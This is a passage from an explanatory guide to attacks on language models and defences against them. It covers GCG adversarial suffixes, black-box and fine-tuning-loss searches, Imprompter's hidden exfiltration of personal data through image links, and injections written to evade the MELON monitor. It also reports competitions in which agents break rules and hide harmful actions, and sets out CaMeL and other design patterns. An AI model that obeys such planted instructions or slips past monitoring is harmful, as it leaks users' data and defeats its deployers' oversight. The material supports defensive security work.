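Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one of them, and running the model on every version would take far too long. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), narrows the choice:

1. The program calculates a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if a different token stood in each position.
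2. It shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates for each position.
3. It picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each to find the actual loss.
4. It keeps the version with the lowest loss and starts again, for 500 rounds.

The program has to check the estimates because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

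Suppose that, with a three-token suffix, the model gives the target opening a probability of 0.001. The loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. In the first round, the program tests three token swaps chosen using the gradient. The first raises the probability to 0.002, the second lowers it to 0.0005, and the third raises it to 0.006. The program keeps the third swap and continues.

| Round | Suffix | Probability of the opening | Loss |
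|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A A A | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 | A K A | 0.006 | 5.1 |
| 2 | A K R | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 3 | D K R | 0.2 | 1.6 |

At a probability of 0.2, the model still begins some other way four times out of five if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. But an attacker who sends the message ten times has a good chance of getting the target opening at least once:

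1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for several of them. Zou and colleagues used 25, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They then tested the suffix on 100 requests not used in the search. It worked on 98 per cent of them against the open model Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the best earlier method had worked on 35 per cent. A reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

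### Trying the string on a closed model

Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), which many developers keep private. An attacker can instead run the search on open models and try the suffix it finds on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues searched on two sizes each of the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested 388 harmful requests on commercial models.

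| Model, as of 2023 | Requests answered without a suffix | With one suffix | With at least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. The PaLM 2 figures favor the attack because the researchers generated eight replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any one complied. They suggested that the attack transferred well to the GPT models partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies.

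Strengthening the attack on one model could weaken it on another. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6 per cent but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2 per cent, because GPT-4 often failed to interpret the request and responded with a clarifying question. Running the search for too long also reduced transfer to other models, apparently because the suffix became too closely fitted to the open models.

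### What happens with newer models

GCG is still a standard benchmark for model safety, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), but its strings transfer much less well than they did in 2023. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to indirect prompt injection. They put random-looking tokens before and after a planted instruction, such as one to send an email, and ran the search on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then tested the resulting attacks on other models, using only tasks for which the search had succeeded on Qwen3-4B.

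The strings succeeded in 22 to 36 per cent of attempts on larger Qwen models, below 2 per cent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models date from 2025. The test covered injections into agents, so it does not give a transfer rate for jailbreaks. A model that resists strings found on other models may still be easy to jailbreak by other means.

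Running the search directly on newer open models gives mixed results. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, although it was more resistant than smaller models. But in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a single suffix meant to work on many requests failed on two Qwen2.5 models. The models agreed to help but then wrote about something harmless, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their responses averaged below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

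A test that checked only for an agreeable opening would have counted those replies as successes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that such tests consistently overstate the attack's success rate, which falls substantially when a model judges the meaning of the reply. A deployer comparing published rates therefore needs to know how each study measured success.

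### What the attacker needs to see

Attackers can search without the weights if they have some other measure of progress.

| What the attacker can see | What the search can use |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The exact loss and its gradient |
| Probabilities of tokens or labels | The loss or something close to it, without a gradient |
| The loss that a fine-tuning service reports | A noisy version of the loss |
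| Only the replies | Another model's judgement of how close each attempt came |

Some developers' services report the most probable next tokens and their probabilities along with the reply. They may also let customers make a chosen token more likely. *PAL* (2024) describes using that setting to push an unlisted token into the reported list, then calculating its original probability. Developers have since stopped reporting these probabilities or now report fewer of them.

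Models that choose one answer from a fixed list can also provide probabilities, and searching for suffixes that work on them can be very cheap. *FlipJev* (2026) describes attacks on one such model, Jev. A search of 2,000 queries to change its decision about one email took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. *JevBreak* (2026) limits its search to 256 calls. Its suffixes name the answer the attacker wants, so a person who read the email would probably notice, but many companies automate such decisions so that nobody has to read the emails. A company can hide the probabilities from outsiders, but this may not help much if the attacker can open an account with the same provider and imitate the company's instructions.

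Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a closed model further on their own examples, also reveal the loss so that customers can follow the training. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) submitted candidate attacks to Google's service as training examples, paired with the output they wanted. They set the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, so low that the model hardly changed. The reported loss therefore showed how likely the original model was to produce that output. Google's service shuffled the examples, so the researchers also had to work out which loss belonged to which attack.

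The researchers' injections succeeded 65 to 82 per cent of the time on the Gemini models they tested. They told Google in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google blocked very low learning rates and required batches of at least four training examples. These limits also restrict legitimate developers, who use the same settings to control their training.

An attacker who sees only a model's replies can use another model to write the attacks. Hofer and colleagues tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one model writes several injections and a second scores the target's response to each. The program keeps the most promising injections and has the first model write variations. TAP produces readable text, usually a false claim of authority. On Qwen3-4B it succeeded in about 45 per cent of attempts, compared with about 24 per cent for GCG, which had full access to the weights. TAP also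 took less than half as long as GCG to attack a single task.

The gradient may have contributed little to GCG's result. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, the search did at least as well on the tasks they tried. In TAP, the attacking model sometimes refused to help or wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. TAP succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts against GPT-5, but when the researchers ran the search four times, at least one attempt worked on 30 per cent of the tasks.

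### An open-weight model behind a public chat box

Suppose the lamp shop runs its support bot on an open-weight model. Visitors see only the bot's replies, but anyone who identifies the model can download the same weights. They can then run the search on their own computer, where the shop can't log or limit their attempts, and type only the finished string into the chat box.

The attacker still has to guess the system prompt, because the string has to work despite it. Searching with several plausible prompts could make the string less dependent on any one of them. The shop may also have fine-tuned its copy of the model. The Qwen results suggest that a string can still work when the models differ considerably, though Hofer and colleagues did not test fine-tuned copies. Keeping the model's name secret is weak protection, since Reddit users worked out which model ran Amazon's shopping assistant.

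Someone who wants forbidden content gains little from attacking the shop, because they already have their own copy of the model and can retrain it not to refuse. They can't download the shop's customer records, its refund tool or its conversations with other people, so the greater danger is an optimised prompt injection. If the order lookup checks the customer's login in ordinary code, no suffix can change what it returns. The shop can also run the same search before launch, with the advantage of knowing its own system prompt.

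### Imprompter: a pasted prompt that leaked personal details

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, used an open model to attack Le Chat, an assistant from the French developer Mistral. In their example, a job applicant finds a prompt online that supposedly improves cover letters. The prompt is a jumble of symbols and words from several languages. She pastes it into Le Chat along with her letter, gets an empty reply and assumes the prompt doesn't work.

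Le Chat has extracted her name, contact details and other personal information and sent them to the attacker in the web address of an image, as ForcedLeak and EchoLeak later did. The image is a single transparent pixel, so she notices nothing. The attacker could also plant the attack text in a web page or an email.

An agreeable opening is not enough for this attack, because the model has to write a valid image link containing details that differ in every conversation. Fu and colleagues therefore calculated the average loss L over many conversations and added a second loss for the fixed beginning of the link:

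L_joint = L + λ L_syn

The weight λ determines how strongly the search favours getting that beginning exactly right. The researchers started from a readable instruction with stray punctuation and usually didn't allow English words as replacements, which made the result hard for a person to understand. Most searches took less than a day. For Le Chat, they ran the search on Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model they believed was close to the one behind the product.

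In a test on Le Chat with 98 conversations from a public dataset, one string for stealing keywords produced a correctly formed link in 84.7 per cent of conversations, and 70.1 per cent of the words it extracted appeared in the conversation. On ChatGLM, another commercial assistant, the figures for a different string were 99.0 and 62.5 per cent.

A string for stealing personal details worked even more reliably on Le Chat, producing a correct link every time. About 80 per cent of the items it extracted were real personal details from the conversation. The paper's headline "nearly 80% success rate" appears to refer to this precision, not the share of attempts that worked. In tests on the researchers' own computers, the string captured nearly half the personal details in each conversation, or three to four on average.

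The search raised the attack's success rate much more on some models than on others. On Mistral Nemo, a plain-English instruction produced a correct link 86 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the optimised string. For that model, optimisation mainly disguised the instruction and helped the model choose more informative keywords. On GLM-4, the open model used to attack ChatGLM, the plain instruction for an image link never worked, while the best optimised string worked about 90 per cent of the time.

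Mistral fixed the flaw by locking down Markdown images in Le Chat, according to Willison's *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024). Like Salesforce's restriction on web addresses, this blocks one route for sending data out but does not stop the model from following the instruction.

### Can a filter detect the gibberish?

The Imprompter strings look nothing like normal writing, so a filter should be able to recognise them. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens it is

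PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If a model assigned every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity would be 10. Fu and colleagues say ordinary text scores below 10 on Llama 3.1 70B. Their keyword-stealing string for Le Chat scored 5,413.

A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study, found that this worked extremely well on emails containing gibberish attacks but poorly on emails containing readable ones. The original GCG search also cannot easily adapt to such a filter. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) added perplexity to the loss to favour natural text, but it was difficult for GCG to produce text that was both natural and effective as an attack, and its success rate fell.

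A month later, however, *AutoDAN* (2023) presented a search that could do both. Its suffixes had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal users' prompts was 126, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked most normal prompts. Text with low perplexity can still seem unnatural to a person. One example in *FLRT* (2024) scored only 17.6 but was nonsense, because the search had exploited the model doing the scoring. Measuring perplexity with two or three models and penalising repeated tokens produced more natural text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different kind of text generator.

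Filters can also reject honest customers' messages, because part numbers, postcodes, misspellings and pasted error messages are hard to predict, especially in a short message. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites evidence that relying on perplexity alone can produce many false alarms.

A long message can hide gibberish if the filter scores the whole text at once. Suppose an attacker puts a 30-token string with a perplexity of 5,413 into an email with 470 ordinary tokens that have a perplexity of 10. The combined perplexity is

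exp((30 × ln 5413 + 470 × ln 10) / 500) ≈ 15

which would look normal. Scoring short stretches separately exposes the string, but it also gives every part number in a long email a chance to set off the filter.

A filter that checks the model's reply does not depend on how the request looks. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), one such filter blocked 52 to 56 per cent of attacks, with similar results for gibberish and more natural suffixes. It checked whether the reply was harmful, so it might not stop an injection that asks for an ordinary action such as sending an email.

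### Do real attackers use optimised strings?

The known attacks on live systems have mostly used ordinary language. Visitors gave the Chevrolet bot plain instructions, the Instagram thieves made polite requests, and the person who attacked Gemini CLI's sorting bot in July 2026 addressed it by name. There appears to be no survey of how often real attacks use optimised strings. Such strings could also go unnoticed in logs, because gibberish may look like corrupted text and a fluent string may look human-written.

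Plain language is usually easier for attackers to use than a suffix found by automated search. Anyone can try it without renting a powerful computer, and Hofer and colleagues found that even automated searches did better with readable text. People can also quickly improve on a search's results. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the readable part of each in 30 seconds or less. Nearly all the reworded requests then worked with the suffix attached.

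An optimised string is more useful to an attacker who knows the model but can't watch its replies and adjust the wording, or who needs one exact output. It also helps when the attack relies on a victim pasting text they don't understand, as in Imprompter.

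## How often attacks succeed and which defences hold

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack AI agents for a month. It placed 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, each with its own system prompt, tools and rules. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk that could open the records of 100 patients but had instructions to open only the current user's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and every model eventually broke its rules in every job.

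Participants succeeded much more often with planted text than by chatting to the agent. Per user session, which could contain several messages, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect attacks 27.1 per cent. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, with success rates of 4.2 per cent for direct attacks and 36.8 per cent for indirect ones.

The competition's best-known finding is that most agents break their rules within 10 to 100 tries. The researchers selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked on at least one model and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios. The finding therefore applies to attackers who have a collection of proven attacks, not to newcomers typing into a chat box. An attacker could realistically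 have such a collection because people share attack texts that work.

### The later competition on planted text

Gray Swan then ran a competition limited to indirect injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

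Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2 per cent of attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeding and at least one success in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the least vulnerable, at 0.5 per cent, but attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone emailing a real company usually has neither advantage. But the rates also average over many unskilled attempts, so a capable attacker could exceed them even with less information. The scoring was based on what the model said and tried to do, so the rates don't reflect a deployer's own permission checks.

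Newer models resist these particular attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of the competition's attacks succeeded when researchers replayed them against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But a replayed attack can't adjust to the new model, so this is an easier test than facing the people who wrote the attacks.

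Attacks still succeed far more often against some of the models that companies choose because they are cheap. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in documents that a model had to process. These attacks succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent on the older GPT-4o and 89.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude's rate also varied widely by type of attack. Attempts to override its instructions never worked and attempts to steal data worked 2 per cent of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often than 10.7 per cent of the time.

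The measured success rate can also depend on how results are judged. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of indirect injection against software that turns DeepSeek's models into agents. Its two judging methods gave similar rates of complete success, at 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but different rates of partial success, at 2.0 and 7.3 per cent. The partial rates also matter to a deployer that would be harmed by a half-finished attack, such as one in which a file has been copied but not yet sent.

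### What a public chat box does to the odds

A success rate of one in a thousand sounds reassuring, and for a tool that only a few trusted employees can use it may be. A public chatbot lets anyone try again for nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 10,000, this comes to

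1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

so a breach is all but certain.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The number of attempted attacks matters, not the number of visitors. A shop with 10,000 customers a month may see only a handful of attacks, most of which may be jokes. But one person using a program can make 10,000 attempts, and the deployer does not control whether anyone does.

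The attempts are not really independent, so the formula can either overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when some systems are much easier to break than others. Suppose attacks succeed 0.2 per cent of the time against half of all bots and never against the other half. The average success rate is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts on a randomly chosen bot succeeds is about 50 per cent, not the 99.99 per cent the formula gives. Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose 0.5 per cent average included 24 scenarios in which nobody succeeded. A deployer cannot easily tell whether its own bot is one that can be broken.

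The formula understates the danger when attackers learn. One participant in the 2026 competition found a template that presented the agent's work as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Once such a template circulates, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Even so, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so a constant rate is a fair approximation for a large crowd over a few weeks.

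Deployers can also lower an attack's chance of success while it is under way, for example by blocking an account after ten suspicious messages. This limits the number of attempts, although an attacker can open more accounts. Blocking accounts does little against planted emails, which can come from a different address each time.

### Delimiters, instruction training and filters

Most products use some mix of three kinds of protection. The simplest is to change the text around the untrusted input. Developers can put delimiters before and after the untrusted text and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, marks or encodes the untrusted text to make its origin more obvious. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has stopped following it.

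Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. They show it many examples in which a document or tool result contains a command, and reward it for continuing the user's task. This is better than a delimiter alone because it teaches the model to ignore such commands. But training can only include attacks that somebody has thought of or generated.

An injection filter is often a small model trained on known injections and ordinary messages. It reads untrusted text before the main model does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The deployer can add one without changing the main model, and an attacker then has to get past both. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions showed that a filter can be very effective when it covers a narrow subject. Injections, however, have no subject in common, since almost any request could be one.

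### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences of these and related kinds. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They objected that people who propose a defence usually test it with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a generic search such as GCG (the method that finds adversarial suffixes) without adjusting the search to the defence. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

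The researchers' own attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, kept the best and wrote new versions of them. In the search attack, one model wrote the new versions and another commented on how the last ones had failed. The reinforcement-learning attack also updated the attacking model's weights based on what worked. The researchers chose whichever method seemed most promising for each defence, and also used gradients against one defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

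| Defence | How it works | Result of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; sandwiching | Changes the text around the input | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a prompt that a program optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Succeeded in every case tested |
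| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the input | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Redirected the model to another task, with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

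Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2 per cent. The adapted attacks did not need unusual text. One attack on sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, which is how sandwiching works, then made no difference because the model was already treating the malicious action as part of that request.

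An attacker can exploit how a defence works, as in the case of MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent takes the same action again, the tool results must have prompted it, so MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program a description of this method. The program soon produced injections that told the model to behave normally if it was writing a summary, so the agent did not repeat the malicious action in the second run.

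Many of the texts that got past filters resembled ordinary office notes, such as a policy that staff must delete a temporary file after moving a meeting. A filter strict enough to block them would also block real notes. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier for a similar reason.

These success rates are not comparable with those from the competitions. The competitions measured the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while most of the rates in the table measure the share of test tasks for which a long search found a working attack. The researchers also used a lot of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score, whereas a visitor to a shop's website sees only whether the message got through. The study therefore shows that a determined person can find working attacks, but it does not show that nine in ten messages from the public will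 succeed.

The human results suggest that hiding the confidence score would help less than hoped. Participants had limited feedback and still beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of tasks that both attempted, the search program succeeded on 69 per cent, while the humans as a group succeeded on all of them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they stop careless attackers and take few resources to run.

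### A test in which only an output check held

A smaller study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), compared protections that a deployer can add without retraining the model. The researchers put three invented secrets into a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another copy of the model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages a round and used the replies to improve the next ten. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper twice recommends tools like the company's.

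The table shows when each defence first suffered a severe leak, roughly equivalent to revealing all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Labels that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the rest of the prompt | 277 |
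| Filter on the model's replies | None in 500 rounds |

In the first 25 rounds, none of these defences failed completely, but all except the reply filter began to leak, with worst scores between 0.05 and 0.7 out of 1. The severe leaks came later and abruptly, when one reply gave nearly everything away after a long run of mostly harmless ones. A low leak rate in earlier rounds therefore did not reliably predict the next round.

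The successful filter was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with every other defence added, and recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. The design is good because an attacker's wording cannot change how the code compares text.

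But the test could hardly have caught this filter failing, because the filter and the program that scored the leaks both looked for exact text from the prompt. If the model had written a password backwards or in a simple code, the reply would have passed the filter and scored zero, even though an attacker would have been able to read the password. The result shows that the filter stops verbatim leaks. Keeping passwords out of the prompt is still the dependable way to stop other leaks.

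The study also contains evidence against its main claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored only 0.1 out of 1. Leaking a single secret would have added 0.3, so no secrets got out. Defences that fail individually can evidently be much stronger together, at least against this attacker.

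### Gaps in the standard tests

If people choose defences by their scores on standard tests, their choice depends on which attacks those tests contain. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and sorted thousands of them into six classes by how they manipulate the model. These classes include text that imitates a trusted source, disguises the request, or gives the model a reason to comply. Attacks usually combined several techniques.

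They found that widely used tests for agents cover only part of this range. In LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people adapted their attacks to a defended email assistant, participants favoured the kinds of manipulation that these tests undersample. A developer could therefore improve its score by training on the kinds common in the tests and still leave customers exposed to the ones attackers prefer.

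The researchers proposed the six classes themselves, and they describe the coverage as a hypothesis that a new attack could disprove. The classes are still a reasonable basis for a checklist, because a deployer that tests its bot with twenty versions of "ignore your instructions" has tested only one kind of attack.

### CaMeL, applied to a sales enquiry

Deployers can still limit what a model does after an attack has fooled it. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system designed to restrict what planted instructions can affect, since some will work. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of having one model plan the work while a second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and tests its limits.

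Suppose an employee asks an agent to answer a sales enquiry by sending the company's price list. The enquiry came from a public web form, and the sender included instructions for the agent to collect other customers' email addresses.

| Step | Who does it | What the planted text can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short program: open the enquiry, find the sender's address, send the price list there | A planning model that sees the employee's request and a description of the tools | Nothing, because this model never reads the enquiry |
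| Find the address in the enquiry | A reading model with no tools | The address it returns |
| Run the program and record where each piece of data came from | Ordinary software | Nothing |
| Decide before sending whether this recipient may receive this data | Ordinary software applying the company's rules | Nothing, provided the rules are right |

Even if the enquiry makes the reading model try to look up other customers, the model has no tool for doing so and the program contains no such step. At most, the attacker can have the price list sent to an address of their choice, which they could have done by typing that address into the form. In ForcedLeak, by contrast, the model that read the planted text could also search the customer records.

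The last step matters when a task needs private data. If the employee asks the agent to compare the enquiry with existing customers, the program will open those customers' records, and the reading model will receive them alongside the attacker's text. The model might then put the customers' email addresses in the draft reply. CaMeL labels the draft as containing customer data that only employees may read, so it blocks the draft from being sent to an outsider.

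*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which grants or withholds an ability altogether. A sandbox has to let a sales agent send email, so a planted instruction can make the agent send stolen data in a plausible message. CaMeL tracks where each email's contents came from, so it can allow one email and block the next.

The enquiry can still make the reading model write a false summary, which an employee may act on. Data could also leak through an image URL, as in ForcedLeak, unless the deployer checks or escapes each reply before displaying it.

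### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

The planning model has to write its program before it knows what the documents contain, which is easy for a request like "send the price list" but hard for "deal with whatever this customer wants". *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a common test for agents, but completed only 29.97 per cent of the ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, an agent protected by spotlighting completed 59.85 per cent but was much less secure.

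Those measurements come from researchers presenting a rival defence, who had less reason than CaMeL's designers to make CaMeL perform well. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's performance loss in earlier tests as comparatively modest. They also found that the loss from their own extended version shrinks as models become more capable, which makes sense if badly written programs cause most of the failures. The loss a company sees will probably depend heavily on how predictable its work is.

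CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the typical AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. The increase can be much larger for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output on 17 tasks rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. The whole test still cost only $5.40, so for many companies the tasks the agent can no longer complete will matter more than the added cost.

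CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent received a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a messaging agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

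The first two agents kept the planted text away from their planning models. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent had marked as untrusted became trusted when it was passed to the next.

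They had switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive which data, because any particular set would have been arbitrary. Rules that followed the applicants' data through all three agents could have stopped the email. Their fix passes instructions and data between agents separately. In their test of multi-agent systems, it cut the attack success rate to zero, compared with 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL alone and 12.9 per cent without CaMeL. The laundering attack is thus rare in that test, but a company that buys its agents from several vendors has no guarantee that they all pass instructions and data separately.

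### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many companies don't need an agent that can write its own programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six restrictions that follow from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

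| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only something like yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
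| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees the untrusted text that the other one reads | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal |

A firm with thousands of sales enquiries could use map-reduce to sort them. One model reads each enquiry and returns a score from 1 to 5, and ordinary code rejects anything that isn't a number in that range. A dishonest enquirer can get a 5 but can't affect other enquiries or reach the customer records.

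Context minimisation suits the Chevrolet dealer. The model would turn the visitor's message into a search for the current price of a Tahoe. The software would then delete the message, including its instruction to agree with everything, and have the model write a reply from the search result. The reply would miss any reasonable details that the search had not captured, such as a request to hear about hybrid models only.

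Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar case, a furniture shop's chatbot. Their weakest design uses a model to decide whether each message is about furniture. A visitor can get past it by asking a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message, because the check gives one answer for both. The stricter design accepts only messages that resemble a request on an approved list. It is safer but turns away customers whose questions the shop didn't foresee.

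Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, is a quicker test. Under the rule, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things within one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate with the outside. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes. Meta's own account recovery assistant could do all three, and the check that should have supervised it was missing.

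The rule is easy to remember but somewhat too permissive. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post on a company's public page, but holds no private data, has only two of the properties, so the rule allows it. A stranger could still get it to post something damaging.

### Is a low attack rate enough?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. Evidence from adaptive attacks supports this view. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. A measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tried, and later attackers can try others. Restrictions written in ordinary code don't depend on predicting those new attacks.

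Some evidence suggests that the newest models share the weakness. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* used a group of cooperating agents to attack four versions of Gemini and several open models, and concludes that more capable models might remain vulnerable to more sophisticated injections that develop alongside them. The protections that Google adds around Gemini were turned off, so the attacks tested the models and not the finished product.

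One argument for relying on better models, monitoring and human approval is that no design offers a full guarantee either. CaMeL depends on somebody writing correct rules, does not rule out false summaries and may fail to complete ordinary tasks. If employees find the safe agent useless, they may paste customers' emails into an unprotected one. Models have also improved quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini 3 Pro, because people had written some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference is large.

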